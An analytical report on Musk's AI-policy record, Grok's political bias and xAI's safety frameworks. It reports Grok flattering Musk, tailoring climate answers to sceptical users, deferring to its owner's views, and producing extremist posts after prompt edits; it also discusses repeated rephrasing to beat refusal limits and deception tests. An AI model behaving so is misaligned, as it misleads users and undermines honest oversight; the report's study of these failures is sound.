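In May 2025 the US House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill, and the Senate removed it in July. The ban would have blocked a state law against AI-assisted mass murder as well as one against biased hiring software, so it was a good test of whether Musk cared more about getting the first or stopping the second. He attacked the bill ferociously that June, but over government spending and debt. If he had a view on the ban, it drew little attention by comparison.

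Musk also gave SB 53 nothing like the prominent push he had given SB 1047. Wiener wrote SB 53 as a milder successor, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. xAI published a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the company was complying with the law but doesn't show that it supported it.

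Musk's record also weakens David Sacks's theory that SB 53 was a way to bring in woke AI. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the same subject by the same author. Since Musk opposes woke AI, his endorsement suggests that a person can support such a law for its stated reason.

### Training data and free speech

At the end of 2025, xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it.

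xAI objected mainly on commercial grounds. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the sources, size and cleaning of the company's data were trade secrets, and that forcing it to publish them amounted to taking its property without payment. The motion gave the example of a company that trains a legal model on an unusual collection of court documents. If a rival learned of the collection, it could get it too, and the first company would lose its advantage.

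The lawyers then argued that the law compels xAI to speak, and that the Constitution's protection against compelled speech extends to plain facts a company would rather not mention. Their second speech argument, about ideology, was that California was trying to change the output of xAI's models by exposing what goes into them. A legislative analysis had expressed the hope that disclosure would "identify and mitigate biases".

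Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the most pointed phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. He saw nothing in the wording that suggested an attempt to control the models' answers. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, because the state might fail to show that the summaries helped consumers. xAI appealed. In July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief opposing xAI, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argued that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

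Bernal wrote that some people might use the summaries to avoid models whose training data looked politically biased, and that customers were "entitled to consider" this, a remark that should appeal to critics of woke AI. Under AB 2013, summaries from OpenAI, Google and xAI would provide a little evidence on whether training text makes chatbots lean left. A company that thought its rivals were training their models on propaganda might have welcomed the law, but xAI evidently valued its own secrets more than evidence about its rivals.

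### Colorado and "racial justice"

In its suit against Colorado, xAI emphasized an ideological objection. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, accuses the state of forcing the company to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote official views on "racial justice in particular".

The law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone or grant a mortgage. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included an unlawful impact on a group as well as deliberate unequal treatment. But the definition excluded discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The penalty was up to $20,000 per violation.

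xAI had a point about the exception. It treats similar conduct differently according to its political purpose, much as a chatbot does when it will joke about men but not women. The concern about accuracy is also a serious one. Suppose that a model predicts which borrowers will repay, and that its honest predictions reject more people from one group than from another. A developer who fears a lawsuit may adjust the model until the gap disappears, even if the predictions get worse. The federal government made a version of this argument when it joined the case on xAI's side, claiming that the law would make "demographic calibration" the standard for compliance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

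xAI overstates this considerably in its complaint. The exception permitted diversity schemes but didn't require them. A bank that used Grok to screen mortgage applications would have had to watch for discrimination, but the law wouldn't have limited what Grok told its users about race. xAI had to treat a mortgage recommendation as a kind of political speech to call the law an official orthodoxy.

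The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. Three days later, the court suspended enforcement with both sides' agreement. Colorado then repealed the law and passed a replacement due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*. By mid-November 2026, no judge had ruled on xAI's argument.

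### How well the line holds

Musk's choices are fairly consistent within each subject. He backed a bill on catastrophic harm, and his company signed a European chapter on it, but his companies have gone to court against rules on speech and bias. In September 2024, nine days after Musk endorsed SB 1047, X won a ruling against a California law that made social networks report how they moderate content. X also joined the challenge to AB 2655, the deepfake law, which a judge struck down in August 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Neither of xAI's suits against state AI laws challenges SB 53.

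However, Musk has put more effort into fighting AI rules he opposes than into supporting safety rules. His support has consisted mostly of posts, interviews and a signature on a voluntary code, while his opposition has involved teams of constitutional lawyers and, in Colorado, the Justice Department's help.

His lawyers' arguments could also weaken the safety rules he has supported. SB 1047 would have made xAI publish its safety protocol and a version of its audit report, and SB 53 requires a published framework. If judges apply their strictest test whenever a state makes an AI company disclose facts about its models, they would have to apply it to these laws as well. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that the suit deserves attention for a similar reason, because the law is modest but the constitutional arguments extend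 beyond it. In the Colorado complaint, his lawyers argue that a state may not regulate the development of AI outside its borders. If a court fully accepted this, California would find it hard to impose safety tests on a company that trains its models in Texas.

xAI's trade-secret argument is easier to limit to AB 2013. SB 1047 let companies redact trade secrets from what they published, whereas xAI complained that AB 2013 gave it no way to mark anything as confidential. xAI's lawyers also objected that AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn the public of "risks or dangers", so they could presumably defend a law that did. But if a court accepts a broad rule about compelled speech, xAI won't control which companies use it or which laws they challenge.

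### "Dario is right"

Musk again supported caution in September 2026, when he endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The essay, published on 12 September, argued that companies needed to pace the development of their most advanced models and warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had also expressed agreement by that evening. Musk had signed the pause letter in March 2023, although Berkowitz writes that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

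The post was still a surprise, because that summer Musk had called AI unstoppable and reportedly urged his staff to build it first.

It is hard to know how much of Amodei's essay Musk was agreeing with. In it, Amodei forecast disaster and proposed slower development and outside evaluators working inside the companies, but he argued that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, or else admit that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already on top. He could have put the same challenge to Musk, who did not name in his post any model that xAI would delay or any law that he wanted passed.

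In 2024 Musk backed a specific bill, SB 1047, which called for annual audits and enforcement by an attorney general. By July 2026 he preferred to have rival laboratories check one another's models, with the government as a last resort. At the end of September he stood beside Trump on the day companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. He still calls for AI oversight, but in a much weaker form than SB 1047 would have provided, and the models have become far more powerful since 2024.

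## Has Grok been truthful and politically neutral?

Musk says that Grok seeks the truth while rival chatbots follow a political line. This is hard to test, because people who call a chatbot biased can mean at least four different things:

- It takes one side when someone asks its opinion, for example by agreeing that the rich should pay more tax.
- Readers see a slant in its answers, perhaps because an answer about policing uses one side's vocabulary.
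- It treats opposite requests unequally, writing a persuasive essay for gun control and a feeble one against it.
- It gets facts wrong in a way that suits one side, such as calling global warming mostly natural.

A chatbot can be politically neutral without being truthful or useful. If it refuses every political question, it treats both parties alike but helps neither. If it invents statistics for anyone who asks, left or right, it is even-handed but dishonest. A truthful answer can also seem biased, as when a chatbot correctly says that humans cause global warming and some readers see a slant. Musk promises both truth and neutrality, but researchers have mostly measured neutrality.

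### A left-leaning start

David Rozado, whose tests of ChatGPT had contributed to the early argument about woke AI, tested Grok in December 2023, within days of its release to X's paying subscribers. He used the Political Compass Test, which, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* explains, asks people how far they agree with 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion. Grok's results were close to ChatGPT's. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes Rozado's conclusion that Grok's answers "tend to often be left of center". For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 questionnaires to 24 models. Most of the chatbots leaned left, including Grok, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*.

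Musk replied that Rozado's chart was exaggerated, but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk to make AI chatbot Grok more politically neutral*. He blamed the training text, saying the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense". xAI's Igor Babuschkin admitted that the company had accidentally trained Grok on some of ChatGPT's writing because the web was full of it.

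Either explanation damages Musk's case against OpenAI. He detested woke AI, yet his own company built a chatbot with much the same lean, so a developer can evidently produce a left-leaning model without wanting to.

By 2025 Grok's political position had shifted. In *New results of state of the art LLMs*, Rozado averaged four questionnaires and found Grok 3 closer to the centre than its competitors, which still leaned left. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including xAI, and had Americans judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic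 views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, xAI's the second most, and Google's Gemini models the most neutral. A short instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced the slant that people saw. Westwood and colleagues warned, however, that people can see slant in a plain fact.

Grok's best result was on equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for Democratic healthcare policy paired with one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. A model scored well if it put similar effort and evidence into both responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Grok also refused almost none of the requests.

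Anthropic had an interest in the result. David Sacks had accused it of promoting woke AI a month earlier, and the White House had ordered federal agencies to buy only neutral systems. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, wrote the test and used Claude to mark it. But it reported a slightly higher score for Grok than for Claude, and GPT-5, marking a sample of the answers, agreed with Claude 92% of the time. The result is good evidence that Grok 4 would argue either side on request. It doesn't show which side Grok took when not asked to argue one, or whether its arguments were true.

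### Two unauthorised edits

A company can change a chatbot's politics by retraining the model, which is slow, or by editing its system prompt, which takes minutes. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every user's message, so one new sentence can alter millions of answers. Most of Grok's scandals in 2025 began with sentences added to its system prompt.

In February 2025, users asked the newly released Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had added the line without asking anyone. xAI deleted it. He also pointed out that users could find the line because xAI didn't hide its prompt.

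The instruction was worse than an ordinary political slant because it told Grok to discard evidence based on the conclusion that evidence supported, which is the opposite of seeking the truth. OpenAI's culture was also a strange thing to blame, since the instruction protected Musk.

On 14 May, Grok's account on X started to tell people about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. A question about a baseball pitcher's earnings could produce a reply about attacks on white farmers. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often accused the country of persecuting its white minority. That February, however, a South African court had dismissed the idea of a white genocide as imaginary. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real.

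xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. This would explain why the subject kept appearing in unrelated conversations, because the instruction arrived with every question, relevant or not. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock. The promise of review was an admission in itself, since an employee had bypassed xAI's checks in February too.

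### MechaHitler

The next failure followed deliberate changes by xAI. On 4 July Musk announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. xAI soon added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that the media were biased. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic villain in an old video game. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

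Four days later xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and gave a fuller explanation. It blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours and had fed old instructions to the account. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The effect, in xAI's account, was roughly this:

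1. A user tagged Grok in a thread that already contained extremist posts.
2. The instructions told Grok to match the thread's tone and be engaging.
3. Grok therefore repeated and extended the extremism, although its other instructions were to be responsible and seek the truth.

xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. It removed the old code and promised to publish the new prompt. Musk's shorter version was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

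xAI's explanation is plausible, because language models readily pick up the style of the text in front of them. It doesn't fully clear the model, though. The instructions mentioned neither Jews nor Hitler, so the Nazi character must have come from what Grok had learned in training. Scott Alexander had doubted Musk's "Waluigi problem" because ChatGPT never praised Hitler, but Musk's own chatbot did so after xAI had loosened its restraints.

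### Looking up the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 a day after the MechaHitler posts, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. AFP confirmed this by asking whether humans should colonise Mars. Grok's displayed reasoning began with a decision to look at Musk's latest posts on the subject, and it then offered his opinion as its main answer. Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Grok again checked Musk's posts first. Asked about New York's mayoral election, it studied the polls, then looked for a message from Musk and found none.

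Nobody found an instruction telling Grok to consult Musk's views. xAI said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, since it was xAI's Grok, searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. The company changed the prompt to say that answers should come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the prompt that tells Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values" even if it finds search results about itself. Because of the MechaHitler episode, the prompt also tells Grok to reject any vulgar answers by earlier versions that turn up in a search.

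If Musk's theory of AI safety is right, this episode should worry him more than the rogue edits. An employee can delete a bad instruction, but here the model presented its owner's opinions as the answer without any instruction to do so.

Musk also intervened personally. That July, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes. Both answers are opinions rather than checkable facts, so Musk had replaced one opinion with another that he shared.

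The *New York Times* tried to measure the combined effect of such changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok repeatedly, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at some point. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk's campaign against woke AI was largely about social issues, so his company's edits had moved Grok in the opposite direction from the one he wanted on some of the subjects he cared about most.

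### Neutral on average

Grok appears to pass one large test of political neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed issues, again without knowing which model wrote them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.1's answers earned an average approval of 0.60 from people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.61 from those on the liberal side. GPT 5.4's earned 0.60 from the conservative side and 0.72 from the liberal side, and Claude, Gemini and Llama were also more popular with liberals. These results solidly support Musk's complaint about his rivals, and on average Grok had no lean.

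But Grok achieved this balance by pleasing liberals less. Conservatives liked Claude's answers (0.64) and Gemini's (0.62) slightly better than Grok's. On 19 of the 20 issues, at least one other answer in the study would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's average also hid large differences between issues. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

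*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found the same inconsistency when it tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, scoring them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied almost four times as much as those of most other models, so its distance from zero could easily be chance. An earlier test by the software company Promptfoo, *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, placed Grok 4 slightly left of centre but found it the most likely of four models to take extreme positions. An average near zero is not enough to show that a model is neutral, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

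Grok's lean can be easier to see outside the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six models on 107 propositions in Sweden's 2026 election, scoring support from −2 to +2. Grok differed most from the others. It scored +1.40 on imprisoning children, compared with an average of +0.63 for the other five, and −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, compared with their average of +0.83.

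### Different users, different answers

All these tests treat a chatbot as if it gave everyone the same answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, dropped that assumption and ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including Grok 4.3. In each, an imaginary user chatted about a subject, revealed a political view, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 10, where 10 on abortion meant legal in all cases. (The judges were GPT-5.5 and Claude, both competitors of Grok, but the main results held with either judge alone.)

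Grok declined to take a position in 85% of its answers on abortion. When it did take one, it gave strongly liberal users answers averaging about 4, close to neutral, and strongly conservative users answers near 0, a total ban, so it agreed with conservatives but not with liberals. GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone and had the opposite fault, agreeing warmly with liberals and offering conservatives a compromise. The result for Grok rests on only 122 answers, so the exact size of the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

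Timoneda had run the same script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main test. The older model flattered both sides, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 no longer flattered the liberals. The averages alone don't show this change, because they are 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 if refusals count as 5. Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the change.

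The same experiment included a rare test of Grok's accuracy, using questions about climate change. Scores measured how closely answers followed the scientific consensus that warming is serious and that humans cause it. Grok scored 9.64, close to the maximum, with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted the human cause but played down the severity, and about a quarter called the warming mostly natural. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers practically the same answer. Google's Gemma followed the consensus when it answered, but avoided the question with sceptics about half the time.

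So Grok evidently could give the accurate answer, but gave a less accurate one to people who wouldn't like the truth. When the user pressed for a direct reply, its answer moved back towards the evidence. It also condemned Nazism every time, even to users who sympathised with it, so the failure of July 2025 did not recur there. But adjusting a scientific answer to suit the listener is much closer to what Musk calls lying than declining to tell a joke is. It also resembles the flattery that led to unrelated misbehaviour in the fine-tuning experiments on other models.

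### Who should I vote for?

The most lopsided result came just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the prompt required one name and told the models not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides". Each model could search the web and answered three times per race.

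When Grok named a Democrat or a Republican, it chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers (92%). GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). Both usually favored the same party even in districts that leaned heavily the other way. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

Some of the difference may come from the models' search results. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Lin (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that when Convovo turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because Convovo changed the search and the question together, it is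 unclear which change made Grok refuse.

Few voters would have received these recommendations, because Convovo used the API, the connection companies use to build software on the models, and both consumer apps declined to answer the same question. Even through the API, both models refused hundreds of times. But when the test ruled out a balanced answer, Grok chose one party nine times out of ten, despite its near-perfect average in the approval study.

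### Grokipedia

Musk extended the campaign to reference works in October 2025, when xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. He had called its human-edited rival, Wikipedia, "Wokepedia". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia drew heavily on Wikipedia. Its articles were longer and had more citations, but its standards for sources were much looser than Wikipedia's. Some articles cited conversations with Grok.

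*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, the program rated 89% of Republicans' biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies showed no shift on average.

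The politicians' voting records suggest an explanation for this other than favouritism towards Republicans. Among 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the apparent politics of a biography followed the politics of its subject on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved left and the most conservative ones' moved right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no clear sign of extra help for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000.

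But the program doesn't distinguish between taking a side and describing one. Koch and Posztos's main example is a sentence about Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signing an abortion ban. Grokipedia's version starts by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program's estimate of the probability that the author was conservative rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. The description is accurate, and a neutral writer might well use it.

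In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more positive about politicians on the economic right and more negative about supporters of gay rights, while Wikipedia's were somewhat more positive about social liberals. One of the models was Grok, which might be expected to favour Grokipedia. It also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin of the four. No humans checked these ratings, and the models often disagreed about how biased an article was.

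### Published prompts, defiant answers and steered rivals

xAI's defenders can fairly say that it is unusually open, since anyone can read the prompts that it publishes. This let outsiders spot the "politically incorrect" line in July 2025 within hours. But a prompt shows only the last layer of a chatbot's education. It doesn't show what xAI rewarded in training, and the instructions that xAI eventually blamed for MechaHitler sat in a separate piece of code. In October 2026 Convovo noticed that every question it sent to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words), although it had added no instructions itself. It could neither read nor remove them. They may be harmless, but outsiders can't check.

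Grok also regularly contradicts Musk. It named him as a leading source of misinformation, an answer the February edit was meant to suppress. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. These answers are evidence that Musk doesn't dictate everything Grok says. But he called the claim about violence "objectively false" and said he was working on it. If he treats disagreement as a fault to fix, such answers show only that he hasn't fixed it yet.

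At other times Grok's flattery of Musk has been comical. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* takes its title from an answer Grok gave in November 2025, when the chatbot also ranked Musk above Jesus as a role model and above Hitler at conquering Europe. Musk said users had manipulated it with hostile prompts. They probably had, but a truth-seeking system should be hard to manipulate into flattering one man.

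The defence that rivals also steer their chatbots is correct. Anthropic openly says that it trains Claude on character traits, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal, and that it adds political instructions to the system prompt. Steering doesn't guarantee neutrality, however. In Timoneda's conversations, Claude took a position on abortion 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. In the voting test, GPT was even more one-sided than Grok.

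This justifies Musk's suspicion of his competitors, but not his claim that Grok is the exception. Anthropic and xAI have both stated general targets that critics can test them against, as Timoneda did with Anthropic. But Musk has also repeatedly announced corrections to individual Grok answers because he disliked them, and a chatbot corrected in that way will tend to drift towards his opinions.

### After the slant is gone

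The first Grok leaned left even though Musk wanted no woke training, because the text it learned from was not neutral. This suggests Musk is wrong to talk as if a chatbot would be neutral if companies stopped interfering. To remove the lean, xAI had to push Grok to the right. Its changes moved some answers too far and others in the wrong direction, and left the average near the middle.

Stray and colleagues tried a simpler approach, telling GPT 5.4 to write one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Conservatives gave these answers an average of 0.68 and liberals 0.69, both well above Grok's scores, and on 60% of the issues this was the fairest of the eight answers they tried. People preferred an answer that took their own side, but their approval of the balanced one was on average less than 10% lower. A company that wanted neutrality could get most of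 it by adding a sentence to the prompt.

This approach only suits disputes about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose such issues. Giving each side a paragraph on whether humans are warming the planet would be balanced but misleading. A truthful, neutral chatbot therefore has to present both sides of a moral dispute to everyone, and report the same evidence about a fact to everyone. Grok did neither reliably in Timoneda's test. A commitment to "truth-seeking" doesn't settle which questions are about values and which are about facts, and people fight hardest over the doubtful cases, such as whether a statistic about political violence is a finding or a slur. Someone at the company has to decide, and Musk, who owns xAI, has shown that he will overrule the answer overnight.

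## Does xAI's safety practice match Musk's warnings?

The danger that xAI's models will kill people depends on how the company keeps them from helping a terrorist or escaping human control, and has little to do with Grok's answers about taxes and abortion. SB 1047, the California bill Musk endorsed, is a fair standard for judging those safeguards. It called for a published safety protocol, tests before release, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Since Musk puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, one would expect xAI to do most of this without a law.

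### "X% (e.g. 15%)"

xAI had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the next one, in Paris in February 2025. xAI (2025) released a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris meeting opened, but left the key numbers blank. One planned measure was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on it and the best AI models 35.4%. xAI gave its own limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and wrote that it would choose the tests and set the limits in a later version, which it promised within three months. The draft covered only future models, so it imposed nothing on the Grok that people were already using.

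xAI's draft safety policy relied on benchmark scores more than most of the 12 company policies that METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, compared that spring. This approach had promise because a numerical limit, unlike a pledge to act responsibly, lets outsiders see when a company has broken its own rule. But the draft had "X%" in place of an actual number, so outsiders could not check whether xAI had exceeded the limit.

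xAI let its May deadline pass, and in July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, and Marks conceded that the other laboratories' practices had problems too. (That spring OpenAI had released one model without a report, and Google had been weeks late with another.) Fortune (2025) made the more awkward comparison, with xAI's own promise in Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and risks.

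Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results, so nobody outside the company could tell what the tests covered or whether Grok had passed.

### One in twenty, one in two

xAI published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, together with its first "model card", a short report on Grok 4's safety tests. Grok 4 had by then been in public use for six weeks.

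xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) deals with two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. Its most developed part concerns biological and chemical weapons:

1. With outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, xAI picked out five kinds of help that an attacker would need, such as planning, getting round controls on supplies, and laboratory methods.
2. Automated filters watch conversations for those topics and cut in with a brief refusal.
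3. xAI puts a set of forbidden questions to the model, and its rule is to release the model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20.

xAI also named four tests of what a model knows. Besides the virology test, there was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge useful for weapons, a test that plants a mistake in a laboratory procedure for the model to find, and a set of 40 hacking challenges. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had helped to create some of the tests in the framework, so his advice evidently had some effect. But where the draft had at least left a space for limits on these scores, the final version set none.

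The limit of 1 in 20 is also weaker than it sounds. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would be more likely than not to get an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a topic once will probably block it again, but people who want forbidden answers do rephrase their questions and try again.

To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI relied on MASK, a test of honesty. Researchers ask a model a neutral question to learn what it believes, then ask again in a situation that pushes it to lie, for example by casting it as a company's spokesman. Musk had called training an AI to lie "deadly", but xAI's rule allowed it to release a model that lied in just under half of these cases.

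AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies when told to play a spokesman is mostly following instructions, whereas the catastrophe Musk describes involves a machine that deceives its owners for its own purposes. The LessWrong version of the essay added that xAI never said whether Grok 4 had met the 1-in-20 limit. It also criticised xAI for excusing a model that missed the honesty target because it was meant for programming, although the framework had no such exception.

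Some of the gaps were on subjects Musk often talks about. The framework contained no limit on a model's ability to speed up AI research, which is how people usually expect AI to surpass its makers. xAI wrote only that it might survey its employees and count how much of its code AI had written. It also didn't name anyone with the authority to stop a release, and it committed only that it "may" shut a system down in an emergency.

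### The numbers disappear

California's SB 53 led to some small improvements. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version xAI issued to comply with the law, kept both numerical limits. xAI adopted the state's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of its earlier threshold of 100 deaths. In August xAI had written that it "will allow" employees to report breaches anonymously, and in the new version it wrote that it already allowed this.

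Six months later xAI had dropped both limits. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, improves on earlier versions. It treats hacking as a core danger, commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and makes testing a condition of public release. It also adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks, using the terms of the EU safety chapter that xAI signed. But xAI now promises to release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and gives no figure for what counts as unacceptable. The old limits were poor, but outsiders could tell if xAI broke them.

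All three finished versions describe scenarios in which humans lose control of AI as "speculative", such as a superintelligent system that "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". The word is defensible, since engineers have trouble testing for something that has never happened. But Musk's own view is much more alarming than his company's official position. In July 2026, three weeks after the latest version took effect, he told *The Economist* that humans would probably not be in control in ten years.

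xAI does now publish more about its tests than it did in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), released in April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and separately assesses the model's abilities in weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation. In May 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the US government early access to their models. This is much closer to what Musk has long asked for than anything xAI did in its first two years.

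### Seventh of nine

The most recent independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Musk has funded the institute and signed its pause letter, so it seems unlikely to be hostile to him. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They used the American scale, which runs from F (0) to A (4).

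| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
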